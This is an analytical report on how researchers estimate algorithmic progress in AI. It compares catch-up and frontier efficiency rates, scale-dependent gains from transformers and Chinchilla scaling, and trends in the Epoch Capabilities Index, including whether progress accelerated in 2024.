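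*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, uses the older method of fixed thresholds. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks. For thresholds set every five points on the index, he selected the models that had reached each one with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

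The models date from 2023 to 2025. The slopes vary widely because most lines are based on only two to eight models. The compute requirement fell 2x a year at one threshold and 30,000x a year at another. The median slope is 16x a year, a halving time of about three months. An average that Scher weighted toward thresholds with better data is 57x, which he rounds to 60x, a halving time of about two months. Taking other evidence into account, he expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

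One critic objected that the result was driven by Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people believe used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. If such a model is the first to reach a threshold, almost any competent successor will look like a breakthrough. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less estimated compute, but algorithms had not become many times more efficient in that week. The critic suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with inefficient and efficient leaders.

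Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, and the median stayed at 16x. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that the drop in the average was still large for removing what was in effect one model, Grok 3. They still disagreed slightly about future progress. For one capability level, one predicted that the compute requirement would fall 20-fold over the next year, and the other predicted about 13-fold.

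The missing models may matter more than the inefficient ones. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher left it out because no compute estimate was available. Including it would have started that line lower and made it less steep. Errors in the compute estimates also don't average out, because the method selects the lowest values. A model whose compute Epoch AI underestimates can wrongly count as a record.

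### Estimates from prices and from a contest

Researchers can use prices to measure efficiency without knowing how much compute a developer used for training. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it costs to run models on benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score falls 5x to 10x a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for part of this. To limit the effect of competition, they looked only at open models, which any company can host. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3x a year.

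This is progress in inference, since customers pay to run a model. But the price of running frontier models on the benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year over the same period, because the models became larger and generated more text while reasoning.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this estimate beside the 8-month halving time from the 2024 paper and a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. All three imply that requirements halve every six to eight months. But the agreement between the two studies is much weaker support for a common rate than it appears, because the 2024 paper measures the compute needed to train text predictors up to 2023, while the price study measures the cost of running recent models on tests.

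The NanoGPT speedrun instead measures training time on fixed hardware. In this public contest, participants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28. The model may have about 124 million active parameters per token, as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. Training took about 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024. Participants have since brought the record below 2 minutes in 82 steps, each of which cut the time by about 4% on average.

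That is an improvement of more than 22-fold, but the yearly rate depends on the starting date. Since the contest began, it has been roughly 4x a year. But the contest started from a reproduction of GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, and participants could use many techniques that others had developed in the meantime. Over the seven years since 2019, the same gain is only about 1.6x a year.

The contest avoids several problems of the other methods because it fixes the chips, the text and the target, and every record comes with a log of what changed. But participants tune their methods to this particular task, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. The contest also can't measure gains from better training text, because everyone must use the same text.

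### Why the figures differ by a factor of ten

The estimates disagree partly because of noise and partly because the methods measure different things. Scher's estimate measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the increase in the best achievable capability that comes from better algorithms. Catch-up progress can be faster because followers know the goal is achievable, often know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on text the leader's model produced.

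Frontier progress is harder to observe because it requires knowing how well an old method would have worked with today's compute, and companies don't spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train obsolete models. Researchers extrapolate from smaller models instead. The Rosetta Stone method does this with the Llama models and comes closer to measuring frontier progress, but only if the relationship between compute and capability holds beyond the range of those models.

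Someone who wants to know how soon automated research could produce better models on the same chips needs the rate of frontier progress, while governments that regulate models above a threshold of training compute need the catch-up rate. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments will have to lower these thresholds as dangerous models take less compute to train, and cites estimates of the catch-up rate from 3x to 60x a year. If a capability first requires 10²⁶ FLOP, developers could reach it with 10²⁴ FLOP after about four years at 3x a year, or after a little over one year at 60x.

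Post-training explains another part of the difference. The 2024 paper excludes it, while the benchmark scores of recent models include its effects. According to Epoch AI, the first reasoning models improved results on some difficult benchmarks by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. A single gain of that size multiplies the yearly rate by 3.2 when averaged over two years, but by only 1.2 over eleven. Scher's data cover less than three years and include the arrival of reasoning models.

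Reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to use. To check his trend, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about one-eleventh of the training compute, and was more capable. But it produced about seven times as much text to complete the index's tests. Judged by training compute alone, the newer model is much more efficient, though a customer might pay more for the same answers.

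Data create a similar accounting problem. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like algorithmic progress even though someone had to train the large model first. The main Rosetta Stone estimate excludes models known to be distilled, but this filter is imperfect because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. Scher kept distilled models, which makes sense for catch-up progress because followers can use existing models in this way.

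Better data can also improve one measure much more than another. Adding thousands of worked mathematics problems to the training data may greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given score on a mathematics benchmark, with little effect on how well the model predicts Wikipedia articles. Estimates of progress based on benchmarks would then be higher than those based on loss. Some of that gain is useful ability, but some may come from training that targets the tests and does not carry over to other work.

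Measuring time instead of FLOP can also change the result, because higher utilisation and shorter number formats speed up training without reducing the number of operations. This seems to matter little in the NanoGPT contest, though the starting software there was already highly optimised. Rough estimates of the FLOP used for each record suggest that fewer operations account for almost all of the speed-up, and everything else for a factor of only about 1.1.

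Over a longer period, the difference may be larger. Training the largest GPT-2 model cost about $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Hardware had become about ten times cheaper per operation, and his run used about a third of the FLOP. Better use of the chips would explain the remaining factor of roughly 2, but the original cost and compute are so uncertain that the true factor could be close to 1.

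Researchers who know all these estimates still summarise them differently. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho put his best guess for training, including post-training, at 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates to get about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. He gave the most weight to the price-based estimate because he wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. Both figures can be right, since Ho was estimating progress in training rather than in running models.

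If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms account for 38% of the growth in effective compute at the 2024 paper's rate of 2.7x a year, and 59% at Ho's more recent guess of 10x. The table gives each method's central estimate, with the range in brackets where the source reports one.

| Method | Period | What is held fixed | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of image classifiers (Erdil and Besiroglu) | about 2012–2021 | Classification accuracy | 2.5x |
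| Scaling law with a time term (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7x (1.5–64x in the later version) |
| Capability scores and compute (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | up to 2025 | Capability score; distilled models excluded | 6x (1–50x) |
| Most compute-efficient models at each threshold (MIRI) | 2023–2025 | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | 16x (median) to 60x (weighted average) |
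| Prices of open models (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues) | up to 2025 | Benchmark score and hardware prices | 3x, for running models |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2024–2026 | Loss, training text, chips and approximate model size | Roughly 4x in training time, or 1.6x if counted from 2019 |

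## Whether algorithmic gains can be added up across scales and years

The formula for effective compute, E = A × C, assumes that an algorithmic gain is equally large at every compute budget. It also assumes that gains from successive years multiply, so that a threefold gain this year and another next year amount to a ninefold gain.

Researchers often make these assumptions because they lack the data to test them. Ho and colleagues, whose benchmark-based estimate was 6x a year, point out that the compute requirement might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too few models to check. Experiments that train old and new methods side by side suggest that both assumptions are wrong, at least for some of the most important improvements.

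### Two scaling curves with different slopes

Suppose that an old and a new training method follow these scaling laws, where the loss excludes the part that no model can remove:

old method: loss = 3 × (C/10¹⁵)^(−0.04)

new method: loss = 3 × (C/10¹⁵)^(−0.05)

The numbers are invented. With 10¹⁵ FLOP, both methods reach a loss of 3, so the new one saves nothing. With 10²³ FLOP, the new method reaches a loss of about 1.19, and the old method would need 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. The efficiency gain at that budget is therefore 100x. In general,

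gain = (C/10¹⁵)^(0.05/0.04 − 1) = (C/10¹⁵)^0.25

where C is the new method's budget. Each 10,000-fold increase in the budget makes the gain ten times as large.

Suppose that developers switch to the new method once and never improve it, while their training compute grows 5x a year. The gain over the old method then grows by a factor of 5^0.25, or about 1.5, every year. Comparing each year's models with the old method would show algorithmic progress of about 50% a year, even though the method hasn't changed since the switch. This measured progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

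The result also depends on the reference method. Suppose someone then finds an improvement that halves the new method's compute requirement at every scale.

| Training compute | New method compared with old | Improved method compared with new | Improved method compared with old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1x | 2x | 2.4x |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10x | 2x | 24x |
| 10²³ FLOP | 100x | 2x | 240x |

The improved method is always twice as efficient as the new method, so its measured rate of progress is zero by that comparison, but its advantage over the old method grows 50% a year. Multiplying the gains also gives the wrong total. At 10²³ FLOP, the new method's 100-fold gain over the old one and the improved method's twofold gain over the new one multiply to 200, but the improved method's true gain over the old one is about 240. This is because halving the compute requirement has the same effect as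 doubling the new method's budget, and the old method needs 2^1.25, or 2.4, times as much compute to match that doubling.

The same thing happens with real architectures. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts, which they assumed to be twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any scale. The efficiency of this series grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

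### Taking a modern language model apart

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 scaling-law estimate. They first ran ablation experiments on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replacing a modern component with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most components made little difference. The largest efficiency gain, 1.87x, came from moving normalisation (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) earlier in each layer. Replacing a simple older optimiser with AdamW, now a common choice, gave 1.67x, and a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44x. Different schedules for adjusting the learning rate changed efficiency by less than 5%.

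These gains did not multiply even at a single scale. Multiplying the separate results predicted that reverting four components at once would make the model 3.55 times less efficient, but the measured difference was only 1.33x. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplication predicted a 21.7x gain, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car. The engine may perform worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test can exaggerate how much better the modern engine is.

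They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes to see how the gains change with compute. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 11 million. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 6x to 26x as compute rose from about 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. By contrast, modern transformers and transformers with 2017-style components improved at almost the same rate as each other when compute increased. The same was true of transformers trained with the two different optimisers.

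The other large scale-dependent improvement was a better balance between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from the two scaling laws instead of training models. The benefit is small near the scales the OpenAI researchers had tested and grows at larger scales, but stays below 10x for budgets up to about 10²⁴ FLOP.

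To estimate total progress from 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 value on a trend line for notable models. The current version of their paper, from November 2026, puts the total gain at 3,360x. Two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing, together account for 1,309x of this, or 88% on a logarithmic scale, and everything else accounts for the remaining factor of 2.6. The first version, from November 2025, put the total about twice as high, at 6,930x, but attributed a similar share to the scale-dependent changes (2,700x, or 89%).

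The total is much less certain than the share. Sensitivity checks by Gundlach and colleagues give totals from 485x to 35,860x, a range that includes the 22,000x they set out to explain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude. There is also little published research on how to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow their gap with transformers. There is good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute in small models, but estimates of its size at the frontier rely mostly on extrapolation.

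A newer technique provides a more direct test of whether such differences in slope persist. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a way of training a model that starts smaller and grows during the run. Its advantage over ordinary training is 1.6x at 10²⁰ FLOP and should reach 2.7x at 10²⁵. In a test of the underlying scaling law, a run with eight times as much compute as any run in the fit reached a slightly lower loss than predicted. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the advantage grows by only about 8% a year.

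Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated how much of the progress depends on scale. They assigned mixture of experts a constant 2x gain, based on earlier studies. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites estimates of 7x at 10²² FLOP and 20x at 10²⁰. These estimates conflict, since the larger gain is at the smaller compute budget, but in both studies the gain rises with compute.

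### How fast algorithms improve at a fixed budget

If gains appear only as training runs grow, part of what analysts count as algorithmic progress depends on compute growth. Forethought estimated how large this part is, using the first version of the results by Gundlach and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, but it would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These are doubling times of about 7 and 13 months, or growth of 3.5x and 1.9x a year, so holding compute fixed roughly halves the pace. The shorter doubling time is close to the 8 months in the 2024 scaling-law paper.

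Even a 13-month doubling time may be too short. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, which can happen only once, and progress since then has been much slower at that budget. In its discussion of hardware, the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues also gives a lower estimate of progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP: 20x over about ten years. That would be a doubling every 28 months, slower than Moore's law. The doubling time would also differ at another fixed budget, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on the budget.

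How much of the growth in effective compute analysts should attribute to algorithms depends on how much of the algorithmic gain requires larger training runs. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms appear to supply 41% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. If about half of that contribution would disappear without larger training runs, only about 21% of the growth is independent of increases in compute.

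*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency to improvements that developers shared, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. By these figures, shared improvements would supply about 19% of the combined logarithmic growth, close to the 21% obtained by a different method. The similarity may be a coincidence, because this calculation leaves out techniques that individual developers kept to themselves. Those techniques matter a great deal, since the compute that different developers needed to reach the same capability varied by a factor of up to 61.

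It doesn't follow that algorithms would improve at only half the pace if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the pessimistic case with a formula in which algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. In this report's notation, and with A and C in suitable units, it is

E = min(A, C) × C

While A is smaller than C, a better algorithm raises effective compute as in the usual formula. Once A exceeds C, effective compute stays at C², and further algorithmic improvements have no effect until someone builds a larger computer. Automated researchers could then discover excellent algorithms that nobody has enough compute to use.

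Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to do large training runs. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only at compute budgets they would never have, and less reason to improve performance at a fixed budget than if compute had not been growing. If compute stopped growing, they would probably search for different improvements, but the historical record can't show how many they would find.

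Forethought also thinks that scale-dependence could mean either slower or faster progress in future. It suggests that progress at constant compute has been slower than people thought and will remain slow. But if each increase in compute makes new kinds of algorithm useful, the number available at 10¹⁸ FLOP is a poor guide to how many remain to be found at 10²⁷ or 10³². Larger experiments also make such algorithms easier to recognise. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a badly chosen setting could hide the transformer's sixfold advantage, while with modern amounts of compute even a poor implementation would clearly beat an LSTM.

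If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, a fixed regulatory cap on training compute would lose its effect more slowly than an estimate of 3x a year suggests. But a policy that let training runs grow and tried to slow algorithmic research would be harder to maintain, because larger runs would make better algorithms more valuable and easier to find.

### Gains that do not carry over from year to year

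Even if researchers measure each year's gain correctly, they may not be able to multiply the gains. Suppose a new text filter triples the efficiency of small models one year, and new practice problems triple efficiency on mathematics tests the next. The product is nine, but there may be no model that is nine times as efficient at any task. Larger models may need the text that the filter discards, and the practice problems may not help with other subjects. Cheaper chips don't have this problem, because a developer can use the extra operations for any model and any task.

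The strength of this objection depends on which gains last. Transformers and balanced training, which account for most of the gains in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, clearly have lasted, since they help more as models grow. It is less clear that improvements in data last. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data improved results when there was little compute but helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. The relevant measure of performance can also change. A technique that improves text prediction may contribute less to future systems if they gain most of their abilities through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

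*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that the familiar exponential rates combine several different kinds of improvement. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning method added less than 10x between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. He puts techniques for handling long texts in a separate category because he doesn't know how to quantify them. Software that uses chips more efficiently can produce large savings, but these are limited because no chip can exceed 100% utilisation and no number format can use less than one bit. Better data also helps, though mostly with performance on practical tasks and benchmarks rather than loss on a fixed text.

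Byrnes bases his objection to the 8-month halving time on the work of Gundlach and colleagues. If developers adopt transformers in 2018 and then only make them larger, comparing them with LSTMs will keep showing new gains from that one change. He suspects that Dario Amodei's estimate of 4x a year involves double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%. If the company counts the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as compute growth, it has counted the same improvement twice. Byrnes also notes that 4x a year for seven years would be about 16,000x, which he finds implausible. This argument is weaker, because Amodei was estimating the current rate and may believe that progress used to be slower.

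As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. He suggests that this could break down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of logarithmic saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5x | 25% |
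| More efficient use of chips | 2.5x | 14% |
| Better training text | 8x | 33% |
| Total | 600x | 100% |

The hardware factor follows from a known trend, but Byrnes guessed the others to show that his account can fit the total. Other ways of dividing the total would fit equally well. He says he has no experience training language models and wrote the post quickly.

Commenters challenged Byrnes on several points. One listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including the optimiser Muon, which the commenter credited with a gain of about 2x on its own. An author of the paper replied that these were important but came after the period it covers, which ends in mid-2023. The same commenter pointed out that the Gopher models of 2021 reached a given score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute that two model families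 from 2023 needed, without any obvious algorithmic advantage. Byrnes thought better data could explain this, since Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books.

Another commenter doubted that the 2024 scaling-law method would make the mistake that Byrnes describes. Its data include many models from after 2018 that vary in date and compute. If newer models performed no better than older ones with the same compute, the fit should in principle show no algorithmic progress. But the commenter also noted that date and compute are strongly correlated in the data, which makes their effects hard to separate. The equation also has no term that lets the gain vary with compute, so a change in slope may show up as an effect of time.

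### Ho's reply

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 analysis, accepts much of the criticism. He writes in Epoch AI's newsletter that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading because they attributed gains from better data and larger training runs to a steady stream of new algorithms. He points to the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. At 10x a year, efficiency should have improved about a million-fold, but the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain.

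He does not accept that scale-dependence explains everything. His main concern is the extrapolation from small experiments to about 10²³ FLOP, because the way gains depend on scale may change at larger scales. He would also like more than one paper to confirm the results, with larger experiments that test data and post-training directly. The first version of the reconstruction gives growth of 2.2x a year and the revised total gives about 2.1x, both far below his best guess of 10x. These rates are not directly comparable with his, because his includes post-training and the reconstruction covers only pre-training up to 2023.

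Writing in February 2026, Ho gives as his strongest evidence against a purely scale-dependent explanation that models had become more capable over the previous year although training compute had not grown much. He thinks better data is the more likely cause. That explanation has problems too, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic training text still find very fast progress. But if he is right, the compute needed for a given benchmark score could keep falling quickly at a fixed budget, even while the compute needed for a given loss falls slowly.

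## Capability scores, and whether equal steps mean equal progress

Ho's argument assumes that researchers can tell how much more capable models have become. Tracking this over several years requires a measure that still works at the end, and a single benchmark rarely lasts that long. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

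GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, came out in October 2021. In February 2023, the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models solved 54% of the problems. GPT-4 solved 92% a month later, which left little room to measure further improvement. OTIS Mock AIME, a harder set of practice problems for an American school competition, followed in December 2024. GPT-4 solves 1% of these, but GPT-5 solved 91% in August 2025. By then researchers also had FrontierMath, a much harder set written by mathematicians, on which GPT-5 scored 27%. Anyone charting mathematical ability from 2021 to 2025 therefore has to switch tests twice, and can't compare 92% on one test with 27% on another without knowing how much harder the second is.

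### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) connects benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

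Here is an example with invented numbers for three models and two benchmarks:

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark (D = 110, a = 0.15) | Hard benchmark (D = 140, a = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 105 | 32% | 0.1% |
| Middle | 125 | 90% | 5% |
| New | 145 | 99% | 73% |

The models are 20 points apart. Progress almost stopped after the middle model when measured by the easy benchmark, but had barely begun by then when measured by the hard one.

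To get from scores back to capabilities, rearrange the formula:

ln(score/(1 − score)) = a(C − D)

On the easy benchmark, the left side is −0.75 for the old model and 2.25 for the middle one. The difference is 3, which divided by the slope of 0.15 gives 20 points. On the hard benchmark, the middle and new models differ by 4, which divided by the slope of 0.20 also gives 20 points. The old and new models are therefore 40 points apart. We could still calculate this if the old model had never taken the hard benchmark and the new one had never taken the easy benchmark, as long as the slopes were known from other models.

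Researchers have to estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They chose the values that made the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

Benchmark scores alone do not determine the capability scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI set these two models at 130 and 150 instead, so one of the original units is worth about 24 points. Because the zero is arbitrary, scores of 130 and 150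 do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Models with similar overall scores can also be good at different things. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 both have an index of about 136, but the first solves 22% of the OTIS problems and the second solves 51%. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places from images, while several Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The formula still worked fairly well overall, explaining an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40.

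The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. Todd guesses that Anthropic's internal version of the index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's, in which case the two could score the same model differently. Price doesn't affect the score. On its own index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, although Astra cost only about 40% as much per task.

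### The break in 2024

The best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Forecasters often cite this change as a 90% acceleration.

The slower rate is estimated from few models, and their scores are uncertain. In the data behind this estimate, Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. That interval is wider than a year's progress at the later rate. Epoch AI extended the series back to December 2021 and advises caution about anything before 2023.

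Ho and colleagues earlier found a break in the same month, with a 1.95-fold increase in pace. But when they ran their detection method on artificial data in which progress never sped up, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time, so their finding alone could easily have been a false alarm. Another year of data makes this less likely, because the faster pace has continued.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year from September 2024, and the best non-reasoning models by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The table shows some of the record-setting models in each group.

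| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 150.0 | set by convention |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (reasoning) | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (reasoning) | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
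| Claude Fable 5 (reasoning) | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Fable 5 scored within a point of the line for reasoning models, so these data show no sign of another acceleration by the summer of 2026.

The scores of non-reasoning models also make it harder to attribute the whole break to reasoning models. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then by 11 points in the following year. The 6 points a year is the average of those two years. Epoch AI may have overestimated GPT-4, which would make the first year look too slow, but some of the speed-up seems to have come before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

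Newer figures are hard to add to this series. Epoch AI's line reaches 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for a new record-setting model. Globaia, a website that displays Epoch AI's data, now lists a best score of 174, within that range. But it lists GPT-4 at 122, four points below its September value. Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the index on 4 November, which could account for the difference. If the new method spread the scores further apart, some of the apparent progress since September came from the recalculation.

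Small gaps between models can also reverse when Epoch AI updates its estimates. In the data used for the 90% figure, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but in September it was slightly behind.

### Four metrics and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for an acceleration more thoroughly by comparing different shapes of growth on four metrics. Two were the ECI and the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The other two were indices that Epoch AI built, one from several maths benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both indices apply a formula similar to the ECI's to results on individual questions or attempts.

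Epoch AI compared eight curves, where y is the metric and t is time in years:

| Curve | Formula | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
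| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A curve with more adjustable constants can nearly always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error in the curve's predictions of later models' scores. It then added the next model to the fitted data and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the error over the next six months.

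A busy release schedule can make progress look faster than it was. Epoch AI therefore repeated the test on daily values interpolated between record-setting models, and again on only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions stayed the same. Epoch AI also removed individual models, or blocks of days, to see whether a different curve would then fit best. This gives a rough idea of which curves fit almost equally well, but it is not a formal significance test.

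The three metrics that sped up were the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Several accelerating curves predicted each of them nearly as well as the reasoning split did, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. "Reasoning" also covers several changes that happened within a few months of each other. Companies began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute when running models, and the models began to write out intermediate steps. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

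On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted progress best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Recent training has not focused on these conditions, which may be why progress did not speed up. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

The agreement between the other three metrics is weaker evidence than it might seem. The maths index shares MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME with the ECI, so faster progress on those tests raises both. All three metrics also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

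### Whether the steps are equal

Any claim that the pace has changed assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Many useful scales lack this property. The Mohs scale, for example, correctly ranks minerals by which ones can scratch which, but its steps are unequal. Diamond, at 10, is several times as hard as corundum, at 9, a far bigger difference than between most other neighbours on the scale.

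The logistic function determines the size of a step on the ECI. On any one benchmark, a model that improves from 50% to 73% gains as many points as one that improves from 88% to 95%. The formula assumes that these improvements are equally large, but nobody has measured whether they are.

Statisticians also use other S-shaped curves. One of them is

score = 1 − e^(−e^(a(C − D)))

This curve approaches 100% faster than it leaves 0%. When it is applied to the six scores in the earlier example, the models are no longer equally spaced, and what looked like steady progress becomes a slowdown. The step from the old model to the middle one is 2.2 times as large as the next step on the easy benchmark, and 1.2 times as large on the hard one.

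With enough data, researchers could test which curve fits better. In this example, the two benchmarks give different estimates of the slowdown, which is evidence against the alternative curve. It's doubtful that one shape fits all real benchmarks, because a model can score 25% by guessing on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep the maximum below 100%. Even a perfect fit would only give a proper scale for the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Software engineering or scientific ability might rise much faster or slower than those odds.

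Researchers also choose benchmarks in response to the models they have. Epoch AI prioritizes tests that the best models have not yet saturated, and companies try to improve on the tests that people are watching. More than half of the benchmarks listed by Ho and colleagues came out in April 2024 or later, and many of those involve coding or multi-step problems. This choice of tests could by itself make a capability index accelerate. If models' knowledge steadily improves by 4 points a year and their reasoning by 12, an index with a 75% weight on knowledge rises by 6 points a year. If new tests reverse the weights, it rises by 10, although neither ability is improving faster.

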